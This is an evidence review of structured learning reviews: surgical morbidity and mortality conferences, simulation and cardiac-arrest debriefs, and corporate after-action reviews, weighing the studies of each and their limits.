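Slater and colleagues found 21 studies of changes to surgical conferences, most of them in a single department and many based on questionnaires. Attendance was fairly easy to improve. One department moved its meeting from 6 p.m. to 7 a.m., before the day's operations, and more people came. Video links helped where staff worked at several sites. In one randomized study, people who attended by video learned about as well as those who attended in person.

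Clinicians also tend to like redesigned conferences. When presenters in one department described the situation, background, assessment and recommendation in that order, their presentations improved and the audience scored better on a multiple-choice test. Satisfaction alone is a weak measure, because people can enjoy a meeting that changes nothing. *Assessment of the contribution of morbidity and mortality conferences*, a survey of 698 participants in 54 French conferences, found that 91% were satisfied. A more useful finding was that participants were more likely to think a conference improved safety if it analysed cases thoroughly.

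A few studies did look at patients or at the quality of their care:

- A colorectal surgery department made its conference part of a cycle of planning changes, trying them and checking the results. Significantly fewer bowel joins leaked afterward.
- Three hospitals and an outpatient centre analysed errors in a standard way and sent report cards to surgeons and their department heads. Deaths fell after adjustment for age, but the study had no proper comparison with the period before.
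- A heart surgery programme started monthly conferences for doctors and nurses, with a nurse coordinator to see that staff made the agreed changes. Its rating from the Society of Thoracic Surgeons rose from one star to three.

These results are encouraging, but none of the studies isolated the effect of the discussion. The heart programme's conferences were part of a larger improvement project. The hospitals that used report cards restricted or removed the operating privileges of 3% of their surgeons, which might have reduced deaths without any learning at the meetings. Samost-Williams and colleagues reviewed seven studies, none of which had a control group, and warn that hospitals are less likely to publish accounts of conferences that failed.

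*Systematic review of Morbidity and Mortality meeting standardisation* (Steel, Janda and colleagues, 2024) covered 16 studies published between 2012 and 2021, 13 of which used surveys, and found too little evidence to say how best to run the meetings. It deliberately excluded studies that measured clinical outcomes, so it does not show whether patients benefited. Another review, *Defining a high-quality and effective morbidity and mortality conference* (Beaulieu-Jones, Wilson and Howard, 2023), recommends formal preparation, a balance between presentation and discussion, formal channels for making improvements, and a culture of safety.

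Better studies would be hard to do. *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* points out that researchers cannot easily separate the effect of a meeting from everything else that affects patients' outcomes. Any one kind of serious complication is also uncommon, so a single department might need years to detect a real improvement.

### Criticisms and reforms

**Blame and hierarchy.** Residents often have to explain a bad outcome to the senior doctors who supervise them. In the studies that Steel and colleagues reviewed, some clinicians still saw the meetings as punitive. One response is to present cases anonymously. Participants in one study supported anonymity, but it didn't change how much they thought they learned or whether the discussion focused on individuals. Another response is to appoint a trained moderator. Clinicians say that moderators help, but Samost-Williams and colleagues found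 no formal test of whether moderators make people speak more freely.

Some surgeons worry about the opposite problem. Russell (2021), in *Improving surgery*, agrees that the newer focus on systems has rightly exposed flaws in how hospitals deliver care, but observes that conferences now pay less attention to individual surgeons' performance. In the invented case, the hospital may need a better handover, but the resident also needs to learn when a fever suggests a leak. Slater and colleagues complain that discussions of systems often leave out mistakes in reasoning. They pass on a suggestion that experienced doctors describe how their own biases have misled them.

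Everyone at the conference knows that the join leaked, so in hindsight the fever looks like an obvious warning, although patients often have a fever after surgery without a leak. Choosing cases by their outcome makes this worse. Bernstein (2016) notes that a surgeon who forgets to prescribe treatment to prevent blood clots may repeat the error many times before a patient has a clot and the case is reviewed. Hospitals can reduce the problem by also reviewing errors that caused no harm. The title *Evolving from Morbidity and Mortality to a Case-based Error Reduction Conference* (Chathampally, Cooper and colleagues, 2020) suggests a similar change of emphasis.

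A more structured discussion may not remove hindsight bias. After one surgical department introduced a standard format, the share of cases in which most participants judged the complications avoidable rose from 23% to 54%. Participants may have become better at spotting errors, or a fuller account of the case may have made the outcome seem more predictable than it was.

A conference attended only by doctors can miss what other staff know. In the invented case, only the nurse can say what she told the resident. In a survey of 353 paediatric surgeons, 55% considered their conference effective if it included other departments, compared with 47% if it did not. The difference is modest, and only 38% of the surgeons invited replied. Steel and colleagues caution that departments which see the conference mainly as teaching may resent having other professions imposed on them.

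Of the criticisms of these conferences, lack of follow-through has the most direct remedy. Slater and colleagues cite a study that found weaknesses in how conferences explained adverse events in 91% of cases. They also cite advice that a named person or team should be responsible for every preventive step, much as the Army requires. At one teaching hospital, risk managers selected the cases and a quality committee took up the proposals. The conference produced 23 improvement projects in 21 months, and the hospital completed 15. *Organizational Learning in the Morbidity and Mortality Conference* notes that without such a link between the conference and the hospital's quality work, the people who attend may learn without the organisation learning.

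### Legal protection

According to UCSF, US law prevents the conferences from being used to support malpractice claims. This is part of a broader protection for peer review, in which doctors assess one another's work. Details vary by state, but the law generally protects what people say in the review and not the underlying facts. The injured patient's lawyer could not normally use the resident's admission at the conference, but could obtain the nurse's notes and question the resident under oath. The Air Force's safety privilege similarly protects confidential testimony but not facts.

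The protection removes only one of doctors' reasons for silence. In interviews that Liu cites, doctors feared being sued, but they also feared losing respect and felt they were expected to be infallible. In a survey of internal medicine residents, only about half had discussed their most significant mistake of the past year with the supervising doctor, and 76% had not told the patient or family. Fewer than one in three of these mistakes came up at a conference or at the residents' morning meeting.

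The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality sponsored an online journal of medical errors to spread lessons beyond the hospitals that learned them. The journal serves as a national morbidity and mortality conference.

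## How do simulation and resuscitation teams debrief, and does it help patients?

Medical teams debrief after practising on simulated patients, and some hospitals also debrief after real emergencies, especially cardiac arrests. People who discuss a simulated emergency afterward learn more from it than people who do not. In some hospitals, debriefing after real cardiac arrests has been associated with better resuscitation, and more patients may regain a pulse. Researchers have not shown that more adults leave hospital alive.

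### Why simulations end with a discussion

In a typical simulation, a few doctors and nurses treat a mannequin whose pulse and breathing change according to a script. A ten-minute emergency may lead to a 20-minute debrief. Seelandt, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Effective debriefings in the clinical setting*, explain why with David Kolb's theory of experiential learning, in which people learn by having an experience, reflecting on it, drawing a general idea from it and trying that idea out. A simulated emergency supplies the experience, but the team is too busy to reflect much. The debrief gives them time to reflect and draw conclusions to try out in the next scenario.

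In 2006, Savoldelli and colleagues tested debriefing with anaesthesia residents in Canada. After a simulated crisis, residents received spoken feedback, spoken feedback with video, or no feedback. According to *Simulation-based feedback systems in cardiopulmonary resuscitation training*, a 2026 review, both feedback groups improved their non-technical skills, such as communication and decision-making, more than the group without feedback. Adding video made no difference. In a later trial, described in *Effect of Computer Debriefing on Acquisition and Retention of Learning*, 28 midwifery students practised reviving newborns on a screen. Those who had a computer debriefing after each scenario scored higher on non-technical skills in the first session than those who did not.

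### Reactions, analysis and summary

Many simulation debriefs have three phases:

1. **Reactions.** Participants say how the scenario felt and what is on their minds. The facilitator explains what the group will discuss.
2. **Analysis.** The group works out what it did well or badly, and why. This takes most of the time.
3. **Summary.** Each participant names something to remember or do differently next time.

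The Army begins its reviews with the plan. A resuscitation team has no plan because the patient collapses without warning, so it compares what it did with a clinical guideline. For a child in cardiac arrest, for example, the team should press the chest 5 to 6 centimetres deep, 100 to 120 times a minute.

In the 2000s, Jenny Rudolph and colleagues at the Center for Medical Simulation in Massachusetts developed a way of handling the analysis phase called "debriefing with good judgment". They thought that open criticism made learners defensive, but that instructors who tried to seem neutral were no better, because they hid their opinions behind questions and left learners to guess the right answer. Rudolph and colleagues advised instructors to state their opinion, then ask about the learner's reasoning and be prepared to find that the opinion was wrong. They assumed that an apparent mistake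 usually made sense to the person who made it. If an instructor corrects the action without learning the thinking behind it, the learner may repeat the mistake in a slightly different situation.

Suppose a team is treating a mannequin in cardiac arrest, and chest compressions stop for 25 seconds while a doctor inserts a breathing tube. A critical instructor might ask, "Why did you stop compressions for so long? You know the limit is ten seconds." The doctor would probably apologise and promise to be quicker, and the nurse who was doing the compressions would have no reason to speak.

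An instructor using good judgment might say, "I saw compressions stop for about 25 seconds while you were placing the tube. That worried me, because hardly any blood reaches the brain when nobody is compressing. What were you thinking at that point?" The doctor might reply, "I couldn't see the vocal cords while the chest was moving, so I asked for a pause. I assumed someone would start again after ten seconds." The nurse might add, "I was waiting for you to tell me to start."

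Both instructors mention the same error and neither hides that it matters, but only the second learns that the doctor and the nurse were each relying on the other to end the pause. Like the tank platoon that expected covering fire, they lacked a shared mental model. The remedy is to agree before a pause who will count the seconds, which the doctor could not have discovered by trying to be quicker. The instructor's question has to be sincere, though, because learners will probably treat it as another criticism if they suspect that the instructor already has an answer in mind.

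PEARLS (Promoting Excellence and Reflective Learning in Simulation) is a script that Walter Eppich and Adam Cheng published in 2015. It suggests wording for each phase and adds a short step after the reactions in which someone summarises the case, so that everyone is discussing the same events. In the analysis phase, facilitators can ask learners to assess themselves, explore a decision in depth with questions like the one above, or tell learners what they need to know. Telling them saves time, and it makes sense when they lack a fact, such as a drug dose, that they couldn't work out by reflecting.

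### How much does the method matter?

Simulation instructors have strong views about how to debrief, but there is little evidence that one method is much better than another. *Debriefing for technology-enhanced simulation* (Cheng, Eppich and colleagues, 2014) covered 177 studies with 11,511 learners. Most of the studies left out basic details of the debrief, such as its length, its structure or who led it. Only a few compared one kind of debrief with another.

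| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Debrief with video against debrief without | Effect size 0.10 for time taken, from four studies; not significant |
| Expert demonstration and a short debrief against a long debrief | Effect sizes of 0.21 to 0.74 in favour of the demonstration; not significant |
| Debrief at the end against feedback during the scenario | Mixed, depending on the skill and how the researchers measured it |
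| Simulation and debrief against no training | Effect sizes of 0.28 to 2.16, depending on the outcome |

An effect size is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. An effect of 0.10 would put an average learner above about 54% of the comparison group, so video made almost no difference in these studies. The much larger effects in the last row are for training as a whole. The comparison groups had neither a simulation nor a debrief, so we can't tell from these results how much the discussion contributed.

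Objective data may help more than video does. In *Data-informed debriefing for cardiopulmonary arrest* (Cheng, Davidson and colleagues, 2023), 20 teams of four each treated two simulated children in cardiac arrest, with a debrief of up to 20 minutes in between. Half the teams, chosen at random, had a PEARLS debrief without data. The others saw their results on a large screen, including the depth and speed of their compressions and the length of every pause, and went through them with a checklist of targets and advice. In the second scenario, the teams that had seen their data met the standard for both depth and speed 78.7% of the time, compared with 53.8% for the others.

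That gap overstates the benefit, because the teams that saw data were already doing better before the debrief (63.7% against 47.6%). After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated an advantage of 11.7 percentage points, with a plausible range from 0.6 to 22.8. Teams with data also paused for less time around electric shocks, but did not give the first shock or the first dose of adrenaline significantly sooner. The second scenario followed immediately, so the trial does not show how long the improvement lasted. It also can't separate the effect of the data from that of the checklist.

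Rescuers can't judge from memory whether compressions were 45 or 55 millimetres deep, and a video would hardly help. A sensor gives the group an accurate record of the depth, which is what they are trying to improve. Like the fighter pilots' flight data, though, it can't show why people acted as they did.

The facilitator may also matter less than trainees think. Sohlin, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training*, randomly assigned 12 pairs at a Copenhagen hospital, each a trainee doctor and a nurse, to debrief either with an experienced facilitator or on their own. All the pairs were to treat four children in virtual reality, with conditions such as sepsis and a severe allergic reaction. They had 20 minutes to debrief after each case, and both groups used the same adapted PEARLS script. Raters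 who did not know which pairs had a facilitator scored their teamwork in mannequin simulations a week before the training and again a month after it.

Pairs with a facilitator gained 1.2 points on a ten-point teamwork scale, and pairs without one gained 1.4. Yet participants rated the guided debriefs 6.3 out of 7 for effectiveness and the self-guided ones 4.9. Sohlin and colleagues suggest that people may have felt less confident running the discussion themselves. Satisfaction was a poor guide to learning here, as it was for redesigned morbidity and mortality conferences.

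The trial was a pilot that only ten pairs completed, four of them with a facilitator, so it could easily have missed a real advantage for either method. Everyone also attended a lecture and a skills workshop, and no group trained without debriefing, so the gains may not have come from the debriefing. The self-guided pairs had a good script and might have done worse without it.

### Weekly reviews of real cardiac arrests

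In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood. Rescuers perform cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which combines chest compressions with artificial breaths, and sometimes use a defibrillator to shock the heart back into rhythm. To test whether a debrief helps, researchers can measure how well the team performed CPR, whether the patient's pulse returned, and whether the patient left hospital alive. Good CPR makes the pulse more likely to return, but a patient whose pulse returns may still die days later from brain damage or the illness that stopped the heart.

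Edelson, Litzinger and colleagues (2008), in *Improving In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Process and Outcomes With Performance Debriefing*, studied weekly reviews at a University of Chicago hospital. The defibrillators measured chest compressions through a pad and gave rescuers spoken prompts. At each review, six to ten trainees spent about 45 minutes with senior doctors going through the defibrillator recordings from two to four recent cases. One slide showed 20 seconds in which a rescuer did not press deeper despite repeated prompts, while someone gave breaths too fast.

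The study compared 123 patients from the year of the reviews with 101 from an earlier period, when rescuers had similar defibrillators and the same prompts but no reviews. Compressions became deeper, and the typical pause before a shock fell from 16 seconds to 7.5. The pulse returned in 59% of patients, up from 45%, but about the same proportion survived to leave hospital (7% with reviews and 9% before). Only about nine patients survived in each period, far too few to show whether the reviews improved or reduced survival.

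Because the two groups came from different years, something other than the reviews might have improved the CPR. International guidelines changed in November 2005, just before the reviews began, and recommended fewer breaths per minute. Edelson and colleagues reply that compression depth and speed also improved, although the guidelines for those had not changed. They add that only 35% of trainees knew the newly recommended breathing rate before the programme, compared with 58% afterward. Philips, which makes the defibrillators, funded the study but had no part in its design or analysis.

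The reviews may also have worked because trainees expected them. When the researchers left out 31 resuscitations that took place before the month's first review, the results hardly changed. Edelson and colleagues think this supports the idea that trainees took more care because colleagues would see their performance, much as the Israeli pilots flew with the evening review in mind. But we would expect the same finding if the new guidelines had improved everyone's CPR.

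### What happened in later studies

*Debriefing for cardiac arrest* (Couper, 2015), a British doctoral thesis, includes a review, first published by Couper and colleagues in 2013, of 27 studies of debriefing after clinical emergencies, 19 with real patients and eight with mannequins. Clinicians generally performed better after debriefing, though many of the studies had a high risk of bias. When the researchers pooled the studies of real cardiac arrests, debriefing was associated with better CPR and more frequent return of a pulse, but not with better survival to discharge. No form of debriefing was clearly superior.

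A larger British study was less encouraging. Couper, Kimani and colleagues (2015), in *The System-Wide Effect of Real-Time Audiovisual Feedback and Postevent Debriefing*, followed 1,395 patients at three hospitals in one NHS trust. In the second phase, one hospital introduced defibrillators that gave live feedback, another introduced the same feedback with debriefs, and the third changed nothing. Neither programme significantly improved CPR or patients' outcomes compared with the unchanged hospital. Return of pulse and CPR quality did improve across the trust as a whole, but the researchers could not explain why. If they had only compared the hospital that held debriefs with its own past, they might have credited the debriefs with that improvement. The Chicago study had no comparison hospital to guard against this error.

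Couper then tried three formats that would be easier for British hospitals to sustain. One hospital held monthly group meetings instead of weekly ones. At another, Couper met clinicians individually for about five minutes each, and at the third he emailed clinicians a one-page report. The table compares the results with those of the earlier work. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and a higher number favours debriefing.

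| Study | Quality of CPR | Return of pulse | Survival to discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly reviews in Chicago, 2008 | Better, including deeper compressions (44 to 50 mm) and shorter pauses | 45% before, 59% after | 9% before, 7% after; not significant |
| Pooled studies of cardiac arrest, 2013 | Compressions for 6.8 percentage points more of the time | Odds ratio 1.46 | Odds ratio 0.80; not significant |
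| Live feedback and debriefs at one British hospital, 2015 | No significant improvement | Odds ratio 0.65; not significant | No significant improvement |
| Three shorter formats at three British hospitals, 2015 | Slightly deeper compressions (51 to 54 mm); little else changed | 51.0% before, 51.8% after | 18.0% before, 22.1% after; not significant |

Couper thinks the shorter formats had little effect because the teams were already good at CPR. Before the new debriefs began, their chest compressions averaged about 51 millimetres deep, slightly deeper than the Chicago teams managed after a year of reviews. Debriefing might therefore help most where CPR is poor. The formats could also have been too weak, since many clinicians never received their debrief.

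The rise in survival from 18.0% to 22.1% would matter a great deal if it were real. A study would need roughly 1,600 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size, and Couper's study had 986 in total.

The most encouraging result for patients comes from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Staff there held structured debriefs after cardiac arrests in intensive care and invited the whole unit, not only those who had treated the child. *Survival increases with clinical team debriefing after in-hospital cardiac arrest* (Medical Xpress, 2014) reports that CPR improved and that substantially more children survived with good neurological function. Including the whole unit makes sense because different staff may treat the next arrest. But the study took place in a single hospital without random assignment, so it has the same weakness as the Chicago study.

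The International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR), which reviews the science behind national guidelines, suggests debriefing after cardiac arrests in adults, children and newborns, in every setting. ILCOR calls this a weak recommendation based on very low-certainty evidence and asks for randomised trials (*EIT 2025 Supplementary Table S1*, 2025). Debriefing costs little and seems unlikely to harm patients, so a hospital could reasonably adopt it before those trials are done.

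### Why debriefs after real emergencies are rare

In their trial of data-informed debriefing, Cheng and colleagues write that most hospitals seldom debrief after real resuscitations and rarely use objective data when they do. Simulation courses set aside time for debriefing and provide someone to lead it, but after a real emergency the staff have to return to their other patients.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which promotes a teamwork programme called TeamSTEPPS, tries to keep debriefs short and acknowledges that teams often struggle to find time for them. Its *Reviewing the Team's Performance* describes a discussion of about three minutes, in which the team leader follows a checklist and asks what went well and what the team could improve. Three minutes may be enough to notice that a piece of equipment was missing, but would rarely be enough to find out why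 a pause lasted 25 seconds.

Shift patterns make it hard to debrief clinicians later, once the data are available. At the British hospital that offered individual debriefs, Couper identified 211 occasions when a clinician had probably attended an eligible arrest, but held debriefs for only 94. He missed nearly all the others because he could not reach the clinician. The typical wait for a debrief was almost a week, or 12 days if the arrest happened at night. The monthly meetings covered 19 of 224 arrests. For ten of those 19, nobody at the meeting had attended the arrest, so no one could explain the defibrillator's record.

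Even a military hospital can neglect after-action reviews. Gonzalez (2023), in *Rapid Response After-Action Review*, describes a 40-bed ward that called an emergency team to deteriorating patients more than 100 times in a year and reviewed fewer than 20% of those calls. Most of the staff surveyed had some training in reviews, but nobody required them, the ward had no standard form, and staff changed constantly as the military moved or deployed them. Nurses who led reviews also had trouble requiring doctors to attend.

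Gonzalez trained the emergency team's nurses as facilitators and gave them an electronic form. Over 15 weeks, one ward reviewed 48.6% of eligible emergencies. Reports of safety problems during emergencies fell by 75% across the hospital's ordinary adult wards, but only that ward had adopted the reviews, and there were only about four reports a month to begin with. The project is better evidence that hospitals can make reviews more common than that the reviews made patients safer.

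A shortage of good facilitators is harder to fix. According to *Frameworks and quality measures used for debriefing in team-based simulation* (2018), the debriefer's skill is the strongest predictor of the quality of a simulation session, yet many educators feel unprepared for the role. A script can partly make up for a lack of skill. *Simulation in the Development of Non-Technical Skills in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which novice instructors with a script got better results on knowledge and team leadership, but not on the team's overall clinical performance.

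Seelandt and colleagues also blame common beliefs, for example that teams need to debrief only after a disaster, that debriefing is a luxury, or that senior doctors should decide what to discuss. They designed the Zurich Debriefing App to help teams debrief without a trained leader. It recommends a moderator, offers a choice of topics such as leadership or speaking up, and suggests questions for each phase. They tested it with 22 anaesthesia staff, in teams of two or three, at a Swiss hospital. Each team put a patient under general anaesthesia for a complex operation, debriefed with the app for 12.5 minutes on average, then did the same for a second patient. Observers' scores for teamwork rose from 4.27 to 4.66.

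The researchers say this confirms the app works, but they had no comparison group, so the teams might have done better the second time because they had just worked together. The observers scored teamwork but didn't measure what happened to the patients. The operations were planned and nothing went seriously wrong, so the staff had little to be defensive about. The app removed the need for a trained leader, but another anaesthesia team had to look after the patient while the first one talked.

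## Why did many corporate after-action reviews fade?

Companies began to copy the Army's after-action review in the 1990s, but in many it became just a wrap-up meeting or a form that few people filled in. Consultants who studied these companies concluded that managers had misunderstood the method. That is probably part of the reason, but most companies also lack things that the Army's training centres have, such as tasks that are soon repeated and a reliable record of events.

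### How the review reached business

Former soldiers carried the method into companies. Darling and colleagues date its popularity in business to 1998, when Shell Oil began trying it at the suggestion of Gordon Sullivan, a retired general on its board. As the Army's chief of staff, Sullivan had used reviews for office work as well as training. According to Garvin, Sullivan and his staff reviewed how they had answered difficult questions from a Congressional committee.

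Darling and Parry (2004), in *Learning about Emergent Learning, Part 2*, wrote that Shell started its after-action reviews in 1994, with Sullivan already on the board. But Sullivan did not retire from the Army until 1995, so either that date is too early or he did not influence Shell's first reviews.

Reviews were voluntary at Shell, where learning consultants sent a kit they had put together to any manager who asked. "Making AARs mandatory would kill them here," said Jim Tebbe, a manager who promoted the method. In 2001 Tebbe helped a team in Shell's exploration group review its annual planning halfway through the year. The team depended on other parts of the business for information, which often arrived incomplete. Its members discovered they disagreed about how much of the missing information they were supposed to fill in themselves, so some work had been done twice. They brought in a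 scheduling tool to clarify roles and began holding short weekly videoconferences.

Elsewhere, the practice often belonged to a single unit led by a former Army officer. Darling and Parry found such units in security operations at the investment company Fidelity and at a Harley-Davidson plant preparing to build new models. A practice that depends on one enthusiast may end when that person changes jobs. In *The Case for After Action Reports*, the CIA also lists General Electric and L.L. Bean among the companies that use reviews, and remarks that business rarely borrows methods from a government bureaucracy.

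The oil company BP made the review part of a larger programme of "knowledge management", which means getting what some employees know to others who could use it. Slides titled *Knowledge Management* describe a 15-minute team debrief in a "rank-free" setting, built on four questions much like the Army's, and name a US Army colonel, Ed Guthrie, beside them. BP also held a longer "retrospect" after a project finished. Stewart (1999) reported in *Fortune* that the programme had documented savings of $260 million in 1998, but that figure covers all of BP's knowledge management, so we cannot tell from it how much the reviews were worth. The success story that the programme's leader used to win people over was about a team that made an expensive North Sea oil field affordable by spending six months asking colleagues for cost-saving tips, and it did not involve a review.

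BP also struggled to spread lessons from one crew to another. According to a story in Knowledge at Wharton's *The Knowledge Edge*, the company identified the techniques behind its most productive wells and told its other crews to adopt them. The workers resisted what they saw as orders from above, and productivity did not rise until BP spent heavily on persuading them. The Army's insistence that soldiers "discover for themselves" avoids this problem for those who take part in the review, but not for anyone who receives the lesson later.

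Some companies kept reviews going for years. Darling and colleagues listed J.M. Huber, an American manufacturer, among the users in 2005. Todd Henshaw, a former director of military leadership at West Point, later described the company's well-established system. Huber's employees hold a review after every planned project and every significant unplanned event, then post the lessons and action plans to a database that colleagues around the world can search. Each year the chairman gives an award for the best use of reviews. Nestlé USA's head of learning said in Chief Executive's *The US Army's Secret to Building a Leader-Driven, Learning Culture* that reviews had become institutional over about 12 years. That article's writer teaches the method to companies, and neither account includes figures on results.

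### Three organisations that did not learn

Darling and colleagues examined reviews and similar "lessons learned" processes at more than a dozen corporations, nonprofits and government agencies. Although most looked for lessons, few learned them. Three cases failed in different ways.

A large manufacturer held a review of a project that had already broken down twice. One leader had read the reports of the earlier reviews, which had consisted mainly of one-on-one interviews. After several gruelling hours, she realised that the team was "discovering" the same mistakes again. The company had these lessons in writing before the third attempt began, so a deeper analysis would not have helped. It needed to make the new team address the earlier findings before starting work.

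A telecom company had the opposite problem. Its project managers reviewed each project at every milestone and again at the end, and devised a technical fix for each problem they found. They saved the fixes for future projects without trying them on the current ones. Within several months they had added so many steps and checks that the process was causing delays.

This could happen even if every fix seemed sensible. Suppose a new check takes two days and prevents a ten-day delay on one project in 20. Across 20 projects, the company uses 40 days to save ten. A review of the one delayed project would show only the ten days, so the check would look worthwhile. The managers could have tried the check on a few projects and dropped it if it took more time than it saved.

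The third organisation was a public agency that ran dozens of similar projects at once, so a lesson from one could have helped the others while they were still running. But it waited until each project ended, often after years, and then sent the leader a questionnaire about methods, training, communication and planning. Few leaders filled it in, and their answers were often too positive to be useful. Darling and colleagues blame fading memories. The leaders were also grading their own planning, and raters tend to be generous when a bad mark could hurt someone.

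### A meeting, a report or a postmortem

Darling and colleagues trace such failures to three misconceptions about what a review is.

Managers who think of an after-action review as a meeting copy the discussion and leave out the work before and after it. The opposing force at the National Training Center states its intent and rehearses before a battle, then tests its lessons in the next one. A company that only holds the meeting has no clear prediction to compare with what happened and no plan for using what it learns.

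Others think of the review as a report, and some companies even read AAR as "after-action report". Participants then usually learn nothing useful themselves, because they are working for the benefit of some future team and do not expect to.

Companies that treat the review as a postmortem hold it only when a project has failed, so they don't study the projects that went well. "Accountability" in these sessions usually means blame, and people spend their energy avoiding it. They also want to put the experience behind them.

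As a remedy, Darling and colleagues recommend that companies divide a project into short stages, with a brief review at the end of each and a "before-action review" at the start. In the before-action review, the team answers four questions:

- What results do we intend, and how will we measure them?
- What challenges can we expect?
- What have we or others learned from similar situations?
- What will make us successful this time?

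Asking the third question would have led the manufacturer's team to the old reports before it repeated the mistakes. The telecom company would have needed the opposing force's habit of testing a lesson before relying on it. That company met often, learned from its projects while they ran, and acted on what it found, so it doesn't fit the three misconceptions very well.

### How good is the diagnosis?

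Darling and Parry were consultants who helped organisations learn, so they stood to gain if companies believed that reviews fail because people do them badly. They chose vivid cases and did not report how many of the dozen or so organisations held each misconception, or whether those that avoided all three did better. The Systems Thinker's *Emergent Learning in Action*, which tells much of the same story, advises companies to commit to at least four or five linked sessions before judging the method. This advice is reasonable because people need time to trust one another, but it also lets a consultant tell any company whose reviews failed that it gave up too soon.

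Other writers agree that reviews decay. Henshaw quotes the management thinker Peter Senge, who says that people keep reducing a living practice to "a sterile technique". Elinfonet's *A Better Approach to After-Action Reviews* (2023), a summary for managers, similarly criticizes business reviews that have become "pro forma". None of these writers counts the companies that gave up reviews or measures how long the practice lasted.

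Williams (2006), in *How do organisations learn from projects?*, received usable answers from 522 project managers to a survey covering all kinds of project review. Of the managers, 62.4% said their organisation had formal procedures for learning lessons from projects, but only 11.7% of that group, or about 7% of all respondents, said people followed the procedures closely. The true figure may well be lower, because respondents had to click on a link about learning lessons, and 96% belonged to the Project Management Institute, a professional body that promotes such procedures.

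Their answers support part of the diagnosis. Organisations most often gathered lessons only when a project had finished. Those that did so at milestones or regular intervals were more likely to report success on most of the survey's measures, in many cases even after Williams allowed for how well developed their project management was. They were no more likely to say that they avoided blame or learned complex lessons, however. The respondents also thought that lessons travelled badly:

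| Where lessons reached | Share of respondents who agreed |
|---|---|
| From the individual to the project team | 47.8% |
| To other project teams | 35.6% |
| Elsewhere in the organisation | 22.2% |

Yet 65.5% of the organisations at least sometimes built lessons into their processes, so some of the reviews were useful. All these figures come from managers' opinions at one point in time. They show that many procedures existed mostly on paper, but not whether people had followed them earlier.

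Misconceptions cannot be the whole explanation, because soldiers who know what an after-action review is for lose lessons too. The University of Greenwich's *Learning under fire* (2025), on NATO militaries, opens with a lieutenant who complains that his unit "captured the lesson" but never changed its practice. The lesson is in an official database, but the next patrol has no time to search it before leaving. Like the manufacturer's third team, the patrol needs the lesson while planning.

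### What companies lack

An Army unit at a training centre can spend nearly all its time learning, while a company must also serve customers. The table compares conditions at the training centre with those of a typical long project and lists ways a company could narrow the gap.

| Condition | Army training centre | Long company project | What a company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar tasks that repeat | Several battles in a 14-day exercise | One project, perhaps lasting years | Divide the work into stages and review each one |
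| Stated intent | A written order with task, purpose and end state | Goals that shift or that nobody wrote down | Agree on results and measures beforehand |
| Ground truth | Laser hits, vehicle tracks and radio recordings | Memories and progress reports | Take notes during the work; collect dates, costs and complaints |
| Time set aside | Reviews are part of the exercise | The team has moved on to other work | Keep reviews short, as BP did |

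Goals are the easiest of these to fix. An Army facilitator told Garvin that reviews often fail when the boss cannot say what he wants but expects to "recognize it when I see it". Garvin suggests that companies set standards in advance for things such as customer satisfaction, project milestones and the market share of new products.

Repetition is harder to arrange, but some companies have more of it than they realise. Steve Danckert, a former Army officer who ran warehouses for the wine retailer Geerlings & Wade, had to open 16 of them and told his colleagues to think of it as opening one warehouse 16 times. According to The Systems Thinker, the first took six weeks to open and the second, after a review, took two. Practice might have made the second faster even without the review, and the sites were in different states, which makes the two openings harder to compare. Still, the team could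 apply its lessons to a similar task within weeks. The Harley-Davidson plant created repetition deliberately by building trial versions of a new model, comparing each with its assumptions, then raising its standards for the next.

Nobody has tested which of these conditions matters most. Huber's employees post their lessons to a database for strangers, though The Systems Thinker warns against making this an early priority. They are also required to hold reviews, which Tebbe thought would end the practice at Shell. Huber's reviews may have lasted anyway because employees also draw up their own action plans, or because the chairman clearly cares about the reviews.

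### Experiments in factories

Factory teams do much the same work every shift, so they can use a lesson the next day. *The effects of team reflexivity on psychological well-being in manufacturing teams* (Chen, Bamberger and colleagues, 2018) studied 469 unskilled workers in 73 production teams at a factory in southern China. The researchers trained half of the teams to debrief at the end of each shift and gave the other half periodic team-building exercises. Workers who debriefed became less exhausted, less cynical and more confident that they were achieving something, compared with the team-building group. The researchers attributed the improvement to a greater sense of control over the work and more support from colleagues. The effect was stronger in teams that had been together longer.

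This suggests that workers themselves can benefit from reviews, which would give them a reason to continue. But the study was a quasi-experiment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and it measured well-being, not output.

A later field experiment did measure performance. In *The Relative Effects of Design Thinking Versus After-Action Review on Team Performance*, Chen, Vashdi and colleagues (2025) compared after-action reviews with design thinking, a method of solving problems as a team, in a manufacturing company. Over six months, the teams that used design thinking improved more. The researchers attribute part of the difference to a better climate for learning and a clearer division of expertise in those teams. They had argued in advance that design thinking takes a team through more of the steps by which people learn from experience.

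The reviews could have helped and still come second in the comparison. But the result gives companies a legitimate reason to drop them, and managers who replace them with something that works better have not misunderstood anything.

### Retrospectives and incident reviews

Software teams now routinely hold a "retrospective", which is similar to an after-action review. They commonly work in rounds of a few weeks and end each with a retrospective, which gives them the short cycles that Darling and colleagues recommend. MITRE's *Retro Rundown* (2026), a template from a nonprofit that does research for the US government, has ten questions that cover much the same ground as the Army's. Teams using it finish by choosing the three changes within their control that would help most, and give each an owner and a date for checking progress. A limit of three changes would have kept the telecom company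 from adding many of its extra checks.

Engineers who run online services also hold "blameless" incident reviews after something breaks. Suppose an engineer changes a setting and a shop's payment page stops working for 40 minutes. Logs record when the setting changed and when payments failed, so nobody has to argue about the order of events. The group assumes the change seemed sensible to the engineer and asks why, much as a good simulation instructor asks a doctor about a long pause in compressions. Perhaps the test system used a different setting and the engineer had no way of knowing. The group can then make the two systems match, which also protects the next engineer.

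Other organisations have their own versions. According to Henshaw, Microsoft holds "post-mortems" after every project, successful or not, and circulates the reports on its internal network for comment. KMWorld's *Project teams and KM* describes "pause and learn" sessions at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where a project can last many years. Teams meet at key decision points and after incidents, while they can still change the project.

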